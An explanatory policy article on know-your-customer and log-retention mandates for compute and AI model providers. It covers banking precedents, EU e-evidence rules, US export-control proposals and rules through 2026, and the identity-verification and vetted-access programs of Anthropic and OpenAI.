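# Know-Your-Customer and Log-Retention Mandates for AI Providers and Their Unintended Effects

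## What these mandates ask for and whom they cover

Know-your-customer and log-retention mandates for AI are laws and regulations that require AI and cloud companies to identify their customers and keep records of what those customers do. Some governments have adopted such rules and others have proposed them. The rules apply to compute providers and model providers. Compute providers, most of which are cloud companies, rent out computing power. Model providers offer an AI model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The identity check comes from banking, where it is called "know your customer" (KYC). The closest precedent for the record-keeping duty is in telecommunications.

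### The customer check in banking

Governments require banks to check their customers in order to keep criminal money out of the financial system. In the United States, the duty rests on the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress amended through the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, enforces it. Internationally, the Financial Action Task Force, which the Group of Seven set up in 1989, issues 40 recommendations for member countries to write into their own law. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reports that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

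A customer check has four steps, the first of which is collecting identity data. The federal rule, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, requires a bank to collect a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before opening an account. The identification number is a taxpayer number for a US person, but a foreigner can give a passport number instead.

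Second, the bank verifies what it has collected. It can inspect documents, such as a driver's license or a company's articles of incorporation, or compare the customer's details with a credit bureau's records or a public database. The bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, which leaves room for error. It must also compare the customer with government lists of suspected terrorists and have a procedure for failed checks that covers when to refuse an account, when to close one and when to report the customer.

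Third, the bank checks who ultimately owns or controls a company (its beneficial owners). Otherwise, someone the bank would turn away could open an account in the name of a shell company. The Customer Due Diligence Rule of 2016 requires the bank to identify and verify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, and one individual who controls it, according to FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*.

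FinCEN has already excused banks from repeating the owner check each time an existing company customer opens another account, and on November 17, 2026 it proposed to write that relief into the rule. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and work authorization where other risk factors warrant it, and would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted US businesses from disclosing their true owners to the government. *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that this exemption removed a database that banks had hoped would help with their own checks. The exemption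 also matters for AI because Egan and Heim expected compute providers to verify customers partly against government registries.

Fourth, the bank monitors the account and reports activity that looks suspicious. It builds a risk profile from the purpose of the customer relationship, compares transactions with that profile, and updates its customer information when the risk warrants it.

The monitoring step is the hardest to carry over to AI. A bank looks for unusual amounts and counterparties, which it has to record anyway to move the money. A compute provider has similar information in its billing records, which show chip-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). But a model provider would have to examine what a customer wrote to know whether they were asking for help with a weapon.

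### Four duties: identify, retain, preserve, disclose

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* to the Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty on computer crime and electronic evidence, distinguishes four duties that debates about AI mandates often treat as one.

*Identifying* a customer means establishing who is behind an account. The Convention does not require providers to do this, so they need not register buyers of prepaid phone cards, verify subscribers' names or refuse pseudonyms.

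*Retaining* records means storing data for later as the service generates it. General retention is a duty to do this for all users, whether or not anyone suspects them of anything. The Convention does not require this either.

*Preserving* records means protecting specified existing data from deletion or change for one investigation. A preservation order under the Convention lasts up to 90 days, and states may allow renewal. The police do not see the data at this stage.

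*Disclosing* records means handing them to the authorities, usually under a production order, which covers only records the provider has. Production orders under the Convention usually concern particular subscribers, and they do not let authorities demand subscriber records indiscriminately for data mining.

The duties depend on one another. Suppose an attacker uses a chatbot in March to write malicious code, the police learn of it in June, and the provider deletes its logs after 30 days. A preservation order in June would come too late to save the March logs, and a production order would yield the account details at most. A retention duty would have saved the attacker's log, along with every other user's. Even then, if the attacker signed up with a throwaway email address, the log would show what the attacker did but not who the attacker was. This is why identity checks and log retention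 tend to be proposed together, although a legislature can adopt either without the other.

A KYC duty includes a small retention duty. US banks, for example, must keep a customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes. A log-retention mandate instead covers records of the customer's activity.

In 2023, the European Union adopted a regulation on electronic evidence that covers preservation and disclosure. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*, a provider that receives a production order has 10 days to send the data, or 8 hours in an emergency. Under a preservation order, the provider must keep the data for 60 days, and the authority can add 30. Fines for ignoring an order can reach 2 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover.

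It is less clear whether the regulation covers every AI company. The text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225* (2018) covers services that store or process data for users only if storage is "a defining component" of the service. Cloud storage plainly qualifies. A chatbot that saves past conversations probably does too, but an API that discards each request after answering it may not.

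### Metadata and content

Metadata is information about a communication, such as its time, account and network address, but not its content. Content is what the user typed or uploaded and what the system returned. The EU regulation defines three categories of data. Subscriber data covers the customer's identity, payment details and type of service. Traffic data, which corresponds roughly to metadata, includes the time, size and route of a message, the location of the device, and log-ins and log-offs. Content data is any other data in digital form, including text, voice, images and video.

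For a chatbot, the user's payment card details are subscriber data. The time of the question, the network address and the length of the answer are metadata. The question, any attached file and the answer are content, and a stored record of them is a content log.

The type of data determines who can order it and for which offences. Under EU Monitor's text, a public prosecutor may order subscriber data for any criminal offence. Traffic data and content require an order from a judge or court and, in general, an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, with exceptions for certain crimes such as terrorism and computer attacks. Network addresses fall under the less strict rules for subscriber data when investigators want them only to identify a user. According to the Council of Europe, some states consider collecting metadata in real time as intrusive as collecting content, but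 many do not.

Unlike a phone company, which can connect a call without processing what is said, an AI model provider has to process the user's words to produce an answer. The content is therefore always on its machines for at least a moment, but keeping it is a separate decision. Some providers offer business customers zero data retention, meaning they store neither prompts nor answers after serving the request. A provider ordered to preserve or produce these customers' past content would have none.

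### Company practice and legal duty

AI companies also check and monitor users on their own initiative. In June 2026 Anthropic updated its privacy policy so that from July 8 it could ask some users for a passport or driver's license, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. The checks apply to a small group of users whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, and are meant to give them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). An outside company, Persona, carries out the checks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), proposes that developers adopt their own safeguards, including monitoring for attempts to reach dangerous capabilities and limiting the most dangerous ones to vetted users.

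A company can narrow or drop a voluntary check when it likes, but a mandate sets a legal minimum for every provider it covers, and a regulator can penalize failures to meet it. This difference can matter less to users than it seems to, because a production order applies to data in a provider's possession regardless of why the provider collected it. A court can therefore obtain a passport scan that a company took for an appeal as easily as one it took under a statute.

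### One request through the supply chain

Several companies may stand between a user and the chips that produce an answer. A chip seller supplies the hardware, a data-center operator houses and powers it, a cloud company rents it out, and a model provider runs its model on the rented machines. A reseller may also buy access to the model and sell it on under its own accounts. One company can play more than one of these roles.

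A translator might, for example, paste a client's contract into a drafting app and ask for a summary. The app's maker, a reseller, knows the translator's email address and payment card, and it receives the contract. Its server adds instructions and forwards them with the request and contract to the model provider, using a key that identifies the app company. The provider therefore receives the whole contract but might not learn who the translator is unless the reseller passes on a user number or the text includes the translator's name. The provider runs the model on machines it rents from a cloud company, in a building that someone else owns. The summary returns by the same route.

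| Party | Identity data it could hold | Metadata it could hold | Content it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Translator's name, email address, payment details | Time, translator's network address, size of request | Contract and summary |
| Model provider | Reseller's company and billing details | Time, reseller's server address, model used, length of prompt and answer | Contract, reseller's instructions and summary |
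| Cloud company | Model provider's company details and, after a KYC check, its beneficial owners | Chip-hours, type of cluster, volume of network traffic | Passes through its machines, often in a form it cannot read |
| Data-center operator | Cloud company, as tenant | Power use, visits to the building | None |
| Chip seller | Buyer of the chips, delivery address | None about this request | None |

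Only the reseller in this chain can connect the translator to the contract. The Council of Europe describes the same difficulty in communications networks, where each provider often holds "one part of the puzzle" and investigators must collect the parts. A KYC duty that stops at the model provider's direct customer would identify only the app company. To identify the translator, the law would have to cover the reseller or make the model provider collect identities through the reseller. Bank law has a version of the second arrangement, which lets a bank rely on another institution's identity check only if a federal regulator supervises that institution and the institution certifies its program every year. Applying this to AI would require finding someone to supervise resellers.

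The chain also affects whom the authorities approach. EU production orders go first to the controller, the company that decides why and how to process the personal data. They go to a processor, which handles the data for the controller, only if the authorities cannot identify the controller or if approaching it might harm the investigation. In the example, the app company would normally be the controller.

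Compute providers know a good deal about large customers and least about individual requests. Egan and Heim argue that chip-hours, the type of cluster and how its chips are networked can help distinguish the training of a large model from ordinary use, and that a provider can learn this from the customer's order without opening any files. Some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to open them. This approach suits a small number of customers with long, expensive jobs. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that requests to a finished model are different because they are numerous and small, and programs generate many of them.

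If the translator had used the model provider's own app, one company would have held the name, the metadata and the contract. No provider would have held any of these if the translator had downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own hardware.

### Aims and worries

Supporters give four main reasons for the mandates. Identity checks on compute customers could close a gap in export controls, since a foreign company barred from buying certain chips might still rent them through the cloud. Names and logs could help investigators trace a person who used AI for a cyberattack or for work on a biological weapon. Providers could use age and identity checks to learn which users are children. Stored records could serve as evidence in court, and electronic evidence is relevant in 85 percent of criminal investigations in the EU, according to an estimate on EUR-Lex.

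The mandates raise several concerns. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. Stores of passports and conversations attract thieves. Authorities may use the records for new purposes, and WilmerHale already warns banks that future administrations may ask whether their customer data aided immigration enforcement. Users who expect a record may stop asking about their health, politics or legal troubles. Compliance also costs money, and Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance cost $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022. Some providers may leave a market or redesign their services to hold less data. Determined users may split their work among several accounts, borrow someone else's identity or switch to open-weight models. The records would then mostly describe people the mandates were not meant to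 catch.

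## Identity checks on customers who rent computing power

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A company that cannot buy the chips may still be able to rent them by the hour. Egan and Heim pointed out that in 2023 no law required American cloud companies to verify who was renting. Proposals to close this gap differ mainly in what triggers the check: the amount of computing a customer uses, the customer's nationality, or where its parent company is headquartered.

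### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim proposed that compute providers check only customers whose total use reached the level needed to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. Only a handful of models would have reached it, and since training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, customers above the threshold could afford to comply. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it as better algorithms achieved the same results with less computing, or raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

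A customer above the threshold would supply its company name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address and tax number, along with lists of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key personnel and every beneficial owner, the provider would also collect full names and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number. Egan and Heim expect most companies to have this information ready because their banks already require it.

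The customer would also say in general terms what it wanted the computing power for and name anyone it planned to sublet it to. The stated purpose is hard to verify because training a model and running a finished one both take a lot of computing, and the provider has promised not to look inside the customer's files.

Providers would report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government, so most customers would never be reported. Some of the suggested criteria are simple list checks, such as whether the customer is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a license to receive certain American goods. Others require judgment: unclear funding, large data flows to a country of concern, a director with a post at a research institution there, or a request for far more computing power than leading models need. A university post is weak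 evidence of a military link, so a profile built on such signs would flag some ordinary researchers.

A report would not by itself end a customer's access, so Egan and Heim recommended a separate export rule barring providers from supplying above-threshold computing to companies on the Entity List without a license. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would reduce American cloud companies' market share and push China toward its own suppliers. They also saw an advantage in renting out computing power over exporting chips, because a provider can end a rental at any time, while the United States cannot recall an exported chip.

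The last step is monitoring. The provider already counts chip-hours for its bills, so it can convert them into operations and keep a running total for each customer. Egan and Heim propose warning customers at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cutting off any who reach it without completing the check. They expect few borderline cases because most customers use far less computing power than a frontier training run. Such a run needs thousands of linked chips, which customers usually have to negotiate with a sales team. A customer could still split its work among several providers so that none saw the full total.

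A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to pause service or impose penalties. Egan and Heim concede that the unit might struggle to tell when a provider was failing to check customers properly, because the provider would understand the technology better. They suggest spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers.

### Converting operations into chip-hours

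In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. A provider could convert that figure into chip-hours and look for usage on that scale in its billing records.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so this estimate assumes that each achieves 40 percent of its maximum, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A customer with 10,000 chips would need about 289 days, and one with 100,000 chips about 29 days.

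At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $139 million. No provider would overlook a customer that large. The bigger problem is that a provider that waits for the 80 percent warning may have too little time to check the customer's identity. With 10,000 chips, the warning would come on day 231 and leave almost two months for the check. With 100,000 chips, it would come on day 23, less than six days before the customer crossed the threshold. Checking identity when the customer places the order is therefore much safer.

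The conversion also depends on how much of each chip's capacity the customer uses, which the provider may not know. At 50 percent, the customer would reach 10^26 operations after 56 million chip-hours, and at 100 percent after 28 million. A regulator could avoid missing anyone by assuming full use, but a customer running at 40 percent would then face the check after only 4 × 10^25 operations.

Not all the rented time goes into the final model, because developers run trials and start over. Egan and Heim estimate that the total can be two to four times what the training run uses. A customer that has performed 10^26 operations may therefore have trained a model with only a quarter of them. This matters little if crossing the threshold leads only to an identity check, but it would matter more if it led to a ban.

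### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The government's own plan began as a response to hackers rather than AI. Foreign attackers had been renting American servers, which made their traffic look domestic and let them move on before investigators caught up. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The White House (2021) told Congress that the order rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the president broad power over dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) show that President Biden relied on the same law for the October 2023 order.

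On January 29, 2024 (FR Tracker, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024), Commerce published a proposed rule to carry out both orders. It applied to American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a type of cloud computing in which customers rent processing power, storage or networks and run software they choose on them. A chatbot company's ordinary users fell outside this definition because they cannot install software on the company's machines.

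The customer check had no minimum rental size, unlike Egan and Heim's scheme. A foreign student renting one small server for a personal website would have needed an identity check, and so would someone on a free trial. For American customers, the provider only had to establish that they were American.

Each provider would have written its own customer identification program and chosen its own methods of verification. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have had to collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment, and identify the beneficial owners if the customer was a company. It would also have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify its program to Commerce every year.

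The records also included the network addresses customers used to reach their accounts, with the date and time of access. Because this is metadata about activity, the proposed identity check included a modest log-retention duty. The proposal did not require providers to record what customers stored or computed.

Foreign resellers were harder to cover because an American provider may know only the reseller, not the reseller's customers. The proposal would have required providers to ensure that each foreign reseller had its own identification program, give Commerce a copy of that program on request, and end the relationship if the reseller failed to comply. In effect, cloud companies would have supervised their own distributors, a job that banking law gives to federal regulators.

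Blank Rome notes in *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* that the proposal also included restrictions. Commerce could have ordered providers to limit or refuse accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in a particular country, after finding a pattern of malicious use. Providers with an approved program for deterring abuse could have sought an exemption from the identification requirements.

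A separate part would have required providers to report, within 15 days, any foreign customer they knew was training a large model with potential for use in cyberattacks. The report would have covered the customer's identity, the training run and the security of the model's parameters. Commerce was to define which models counted. Until then, the October 2023 order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data center with very fast internal connections and a maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second. That speed corresponds to 100,000 of the chips in the example above.

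Violations would have carried IEEPA's penalties. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted upward for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

None of this took effect. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the October 2023 order, the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could still have finalized the identity-check rule, but FR Tracker lists no final rule.

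### The objections and the replies

Cloud companies and their trade associations objected to the 2024 proposal on grounds of cost, conflict with foreign privacy law and lost business.

The cost objection is persuasive because the proposal had no threshold. Cloud companies sign up small customers automatically, often within minutes, and a document check could cost more than some of those customers spend. Supporters could answer that the proposal let each provider fit its program to its size and risks. Egan and Heim answer the objection better, but only for their own scheme, which would affect a small number of customers at a few of the richest companies in the world. Providers may already check such customers to confirm they can pay. Egan and Heim suggested combining the two approaches, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones above the threshold.

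The privacy objection concerns laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires a company to have a legal ground for processing personal data. Complying with a legal duty is one such ground, but only if the duty comes from the law of the EU or a member state, so an American mandate does not qualify. A provider would need another ground for collecting a European customer's details, and would also have to meet the regulation's limits on sending data abroad. Supporters can point out that providers already hold names and payment details for billing. This helps justify collecting the details, but it does not settle whether a provider may pass them to the US government.

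Lost business is the hardest of these to assess. The 2024 rule never took effect, so nobody has been able to measure how many customers it would have driven away. A German manufacturer that dislikes giving its owners' home addresses to an American company can rent from a European one. Egan and Heim accept that the United States, if it acted alone, could make its providers less attractive and drive privacy-minded customers to places with weaker rules. They propose an agreement with other countries, perhaps through a new body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force. They also argue that the American position is strong. By their account, American companies owned most of the 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that had enough power for a large training run, and Europe had about a quarter of all data centers.

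### Whether renting a chip counts as exporting it

Export law was another possible legal basis for these checks, besides IEEPA, but the Commerce Department had itself largely ruled it out. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export involves sending a product, software or controlled technology to someone abroad, but a customer who rents a chip remotely receives the results of a computation while the chip stays where it is.

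Lawyers therefore argued that Congress would have to pass a new statute before Commerce could control cloud rentals. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give Commerce that power by extending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to remote access. Any detailed identity check would have to come from rules that Commerce wrote under the new law.

The Cloud Security Act of June 2026 relies on voluntary reporting. This avoids much of the cost and some of the conflict with foreign law, but the providers with the most suspicious customers have the least reason to take part. Before 1985, few banks filed the reports they were required to file because nobody enforced the duty, so there is little reason to expect more from cloud companies, which have no duty to report.

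### The November 2026 rule

The administration went ahead without a new statute. On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on chip sales, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The title uses the administration's term for AI. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It took effect on November 19, and comments are due by January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

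The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the chips but not the rental itself. A company needs a license to export an advanced chip, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country if it has "knowledge" that the chip will go to a data center serving companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies only if the data center gives those customers a significant volume of computing power. BIS will decide applications case by case.

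A data center operator can also become subject to the rule after buying its chips. Suppose a company in Malaysia lawfully acquires several thousand chips for local customers and later rents most of them to a Chinese developer. The rule treats the new use as a transfer that requires a license, even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current holder had no part in the original sale.

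The Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters and data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. A Singapore company with a parent in Beijing counts as a Chinese customer, despite its local address. Data centers should also discover minority stakes, such as 30 percent Chinese ownership of a Singapore company, even though the need for a license depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. The rule also covers indirect access, so a data center cannot safely check only the reseller.

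Much of the pressure to check customers comes from the export regulations' definition of "knowledge", which includes awareness that something is highly probable. The government can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate failure to look, so a data center that never examined who owned its customers would have a poor defense if it claimed not to know.

The export regulations already require the parties to a transaction to keep records of sales, shipments and customers for five years. These records do not include a customer's data or prompts. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this license requirement if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data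 centres*).

**Threshold.** The license requirement for data centers applies above 12 million units of aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The chip in the earlier example performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 16,000. It would take about 750 such chips to reach 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster says that data centers linked to share work as a single system count together. An operator with several sites may therefore need to track how much computing its Chinese customers use across all of them.

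This threshold measures capacity at one moment, whereas the 2023 order measured a total built up over time. At 40 percent use, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The November rule therefore covers customers far smaller than any the training threshold would have covered. It also applies whether customers use the chips to train a model or run one. The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

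Data centers already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions".

The rule amends the Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce issues under the Export Control Reform Act. The legal argument for the rule depends on its being a control on chips. Commerce has long controlled what foreign buyers may do with sensitive American goods, and by that reasoning a ban on using chips to serve Chinese developers resembles a ban on using machine tools to make missiles. The counterargument is that BIS is using its power over chips to control a service it twice concluded it could not control, while a bill to grant it that power is before Congress.

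Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data-center arrangements. The rule's weakest claim seems to be that a chip has been "transferred" when its owner takes on a new customer. A court may not rule on that claim soon, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal regulations. A court is more likely to consider it when a company contests a penalty.

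The new license requirement also seems not to apply when a Chinese customer abroad rents a chip that an American cloud company has installed in Virginia, because the chip has not been exported. The 2024 proposal would have required an identity check on that customer.

### What a training threshold misses

Egan and Heim designed their scheme to find the developers of frontier models, and they excluded the use of finished models. Misusing a finished model takes very little computing power.

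A model that uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token (a word or piece of a word) needs about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 operations per token. A conversation of 5,000 tokens then takes about 10^15 operations, or two and a half seconds on one chip at 40 percent use. Reaching 10^26 operations would take 100 billion such conversations. One of them could contain working instructions for an attack, and no one could tell it from a harmless conversation by the chip-hours used.

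Someone who downloads an open-weight model and rents chips to run it is almost as hard to detect. Renting eight chips for a week provides 1,344 chip-hours, about 0.002 percent of the training threshold, and eight chips is far below the November rule's 750. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify this customer, if foreign, because it had no minimum size, but that breadth also made it expensive. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some smaller, specialized models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons, but they reject a threshold low enough to include every model because it would produce too much information to be useful.

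Most people who use AI never rent computing power. As with the translator's request, the compute provider knows only the model provider, so even a perfect identity check at the data center would not identify these users.

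## Identity checks on people who use AI models

A model provider that runs its own app deals directly with its users, so it can ask them for a passport. Anthropic and OpenAI already ask some users for one. China ties generative AI use to real names, and from January 2027 New York will require age checks that also apply to adults.

### From passport photo to decision

An online identity check usually starts with a photograph of an identity document. Software reads the name, date of birth and document number, and looks for signs of forgery, such as a typeface the issuing country does not use. Passports also carry two lines of machine-readable text with check digits that must agree with the other numbers, a test that catches careless forgeries but not skilled ones.

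The user then takes a selfie or a short video for a liveness test, which checks for signs that the camera is facing a living person rather than a printed photo, a mask or a recording. Some tests require the user to turn their head, while others check a single image for unnatural textures and reflections.

In the next step, the face match, software converts the selfie and the document photo into lists of numbers, called facial templates, and calculates how similar they are. The faces count as a match if the similarity score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine users whose photo is old or badly lit, so no setting eliminates both errors.

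Finally, the system passes the user, fails them or refers the case to a person. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users get several attempts and can then contact the company through a form. OpenAI's process is stricter. According to its *API Organization Verification*, staff cannot override a result, and the company gives no details about individual decisions.

Persona, which carries out Anthropic's checks, also verifies individuals for OpenAI's cybersecurity program. It collects and holds the document image and selfie. Anthropic can view these records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy the images to its own systems. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, but its explanation to users does not state the period. CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* reports that the privacy policy also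 lets Anthropic collect ID numbers and the outcome of the check. The outcome alone would show that someone had passed, and the images are useful mainly for appeals and fraud investigations.

A successful check shows that, at the time, a person resembled the photo on a document that appeared genuine. It cannot show what that person intends to do or who will use the account later. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes checking a user's identity from protecting the account afterwards. To protect accounts, OpenAI requires some users to log in with a physical security key. This makes it much harder to steal an account by phishing, but the owner can still lend the key to someone else.

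### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of ordinary users

Anthropic's July 2026 policy applies only to consumer accounts, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*. Anthropic can check the identity of users whose accounts have not been flagged. It tells users that it may also ask for identification when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks, so they cannot know in advance whether they will be asked.

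In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shortly after their release. Anthropic had no immediate way to verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. The government later lifted the restriction, and Anthropic prepared to restore global access to Fable 5, according to Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science*. With an identity verification system in place, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but only by requiring every user to prove their nationality.

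OpenAI requires verification for certain products and models, including some available through its API. A business may have to supply its legal name, address, registration number and intended use, and OpenAI may screen it for compliance risks. An individual needs a physical ID from a supported country and possibly a selfie. Those who fail verification keep their existing access. Each person can verify only one account or organization, which makes it harder to verify a string of shell companies but also prevents a freelancer from verifying two small clients.

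According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company also occasionally asks ordinary users to prove that they are eligible for its services, and it allows no exceptions. Both companies refuse mobile driver's licenses, which is odd on security grounds because the issuing authority can sign a digital license cryptographically, making it harder to forge than a photo of a physical card.

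### Vetted access to dangerous capabilities

A security tester who wants to know whether a software flaw is exploitable may need the same code as a criminal who plans to exploit it. A provider that looks only at the request has to refuse both or help both. Vetting users lets the provider also consider evidence from outside the conversation. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked while using Anthropic's coding tool, then receiving approval for "dual-use cybersecurity activities" a few days after applying.

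Anthropic offers three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out as follows.

| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
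| Specialized | Authorized high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

The passport check is easier to pass than the other requirements. For Red Team access, a testing firm needs evidence such as a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without these can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show a recent report, contract or client reference. It must also attest to its security controls, including background checks. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized access.

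Anthropic also requires data retention to look for misuse, except for organizations that already have an exemption for certain models, so in practice most vetted users accept both an identity check and a log. It also limits resale by requiring separate approval before a firm uses its access on behalf of clients. Those clients may receive finished work, but products that let them prompt the model are not yet eligible. This keeps unvetted customers away from the model and so avoids the gap in the translator's supply chain, where the model provider knew only the reseller.

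OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which has two levels, Blue and Red. Since October 1, 2026, individual members have needed a paid plan and a physical security key. Anyone who loses access by disabling the required account security must repeat the identity check and apply again. Organizations that use OpenAI's most restricted cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, through the API must also connect from network addresses that OpenAI has approved.

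In biology, OpenAI vets organizations rather than individuals. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to show that their research fits their institution's mission, name someone responsible for insider threats, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI has made GPT‑Rosalind, its life sciences model, available worldwide on similar terms since September 11, 2026, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

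The case for vetting is that it puts the burden on the relatively few people who need dangerous capabilities. Everyone else can use the ordinary model without an identity check, and the provider can restrict that model more tightly because defenders and researchers can get the capabilities they need through vetting. Vetting also links what applicants do to their name, and often to their employer's reputation. OpenAI argues that the extra information helps it distinguish well-governed research organizations from people with no legitimate scientific need.

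A good record is only indirect evidence of good intentions. An employee of an accredited firm can misuse the firm's access, which is presumably why OpenAI asks laboratories to watch for insider misuse. Vetting also adds little when an open-weight model is nearly as good as the restricted one.

The criteria also favor established institutions. A competent biologist working alone has no organization to name, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. An independent security researcher can get only the lowest of Anthropic's three levels.

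Applicants also have little recourse if a company makes a mistake. In an October 2026 version of its program page, Anthropic listed among its grounds for refusal an organization's legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to share its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are reasonable concerns, but a government that refused a license on the same grounds would normally have to give reasons that a court could review. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion, although rejected applicants may reapply after seven days. OpenAI removed some Daybreak Blue members because of a fault in its verification process, then apologized and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. These problems are stronger reasons to require explanations and proper appeals than to give everyone the restricted capabilities.

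### China's real-name rules

China, by contrast, makes identification a condition of using many online services. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires providers of services such as internet access, messaging or online publishing to obtain users' real identities and to refuse service to anyone who will not give theirs.

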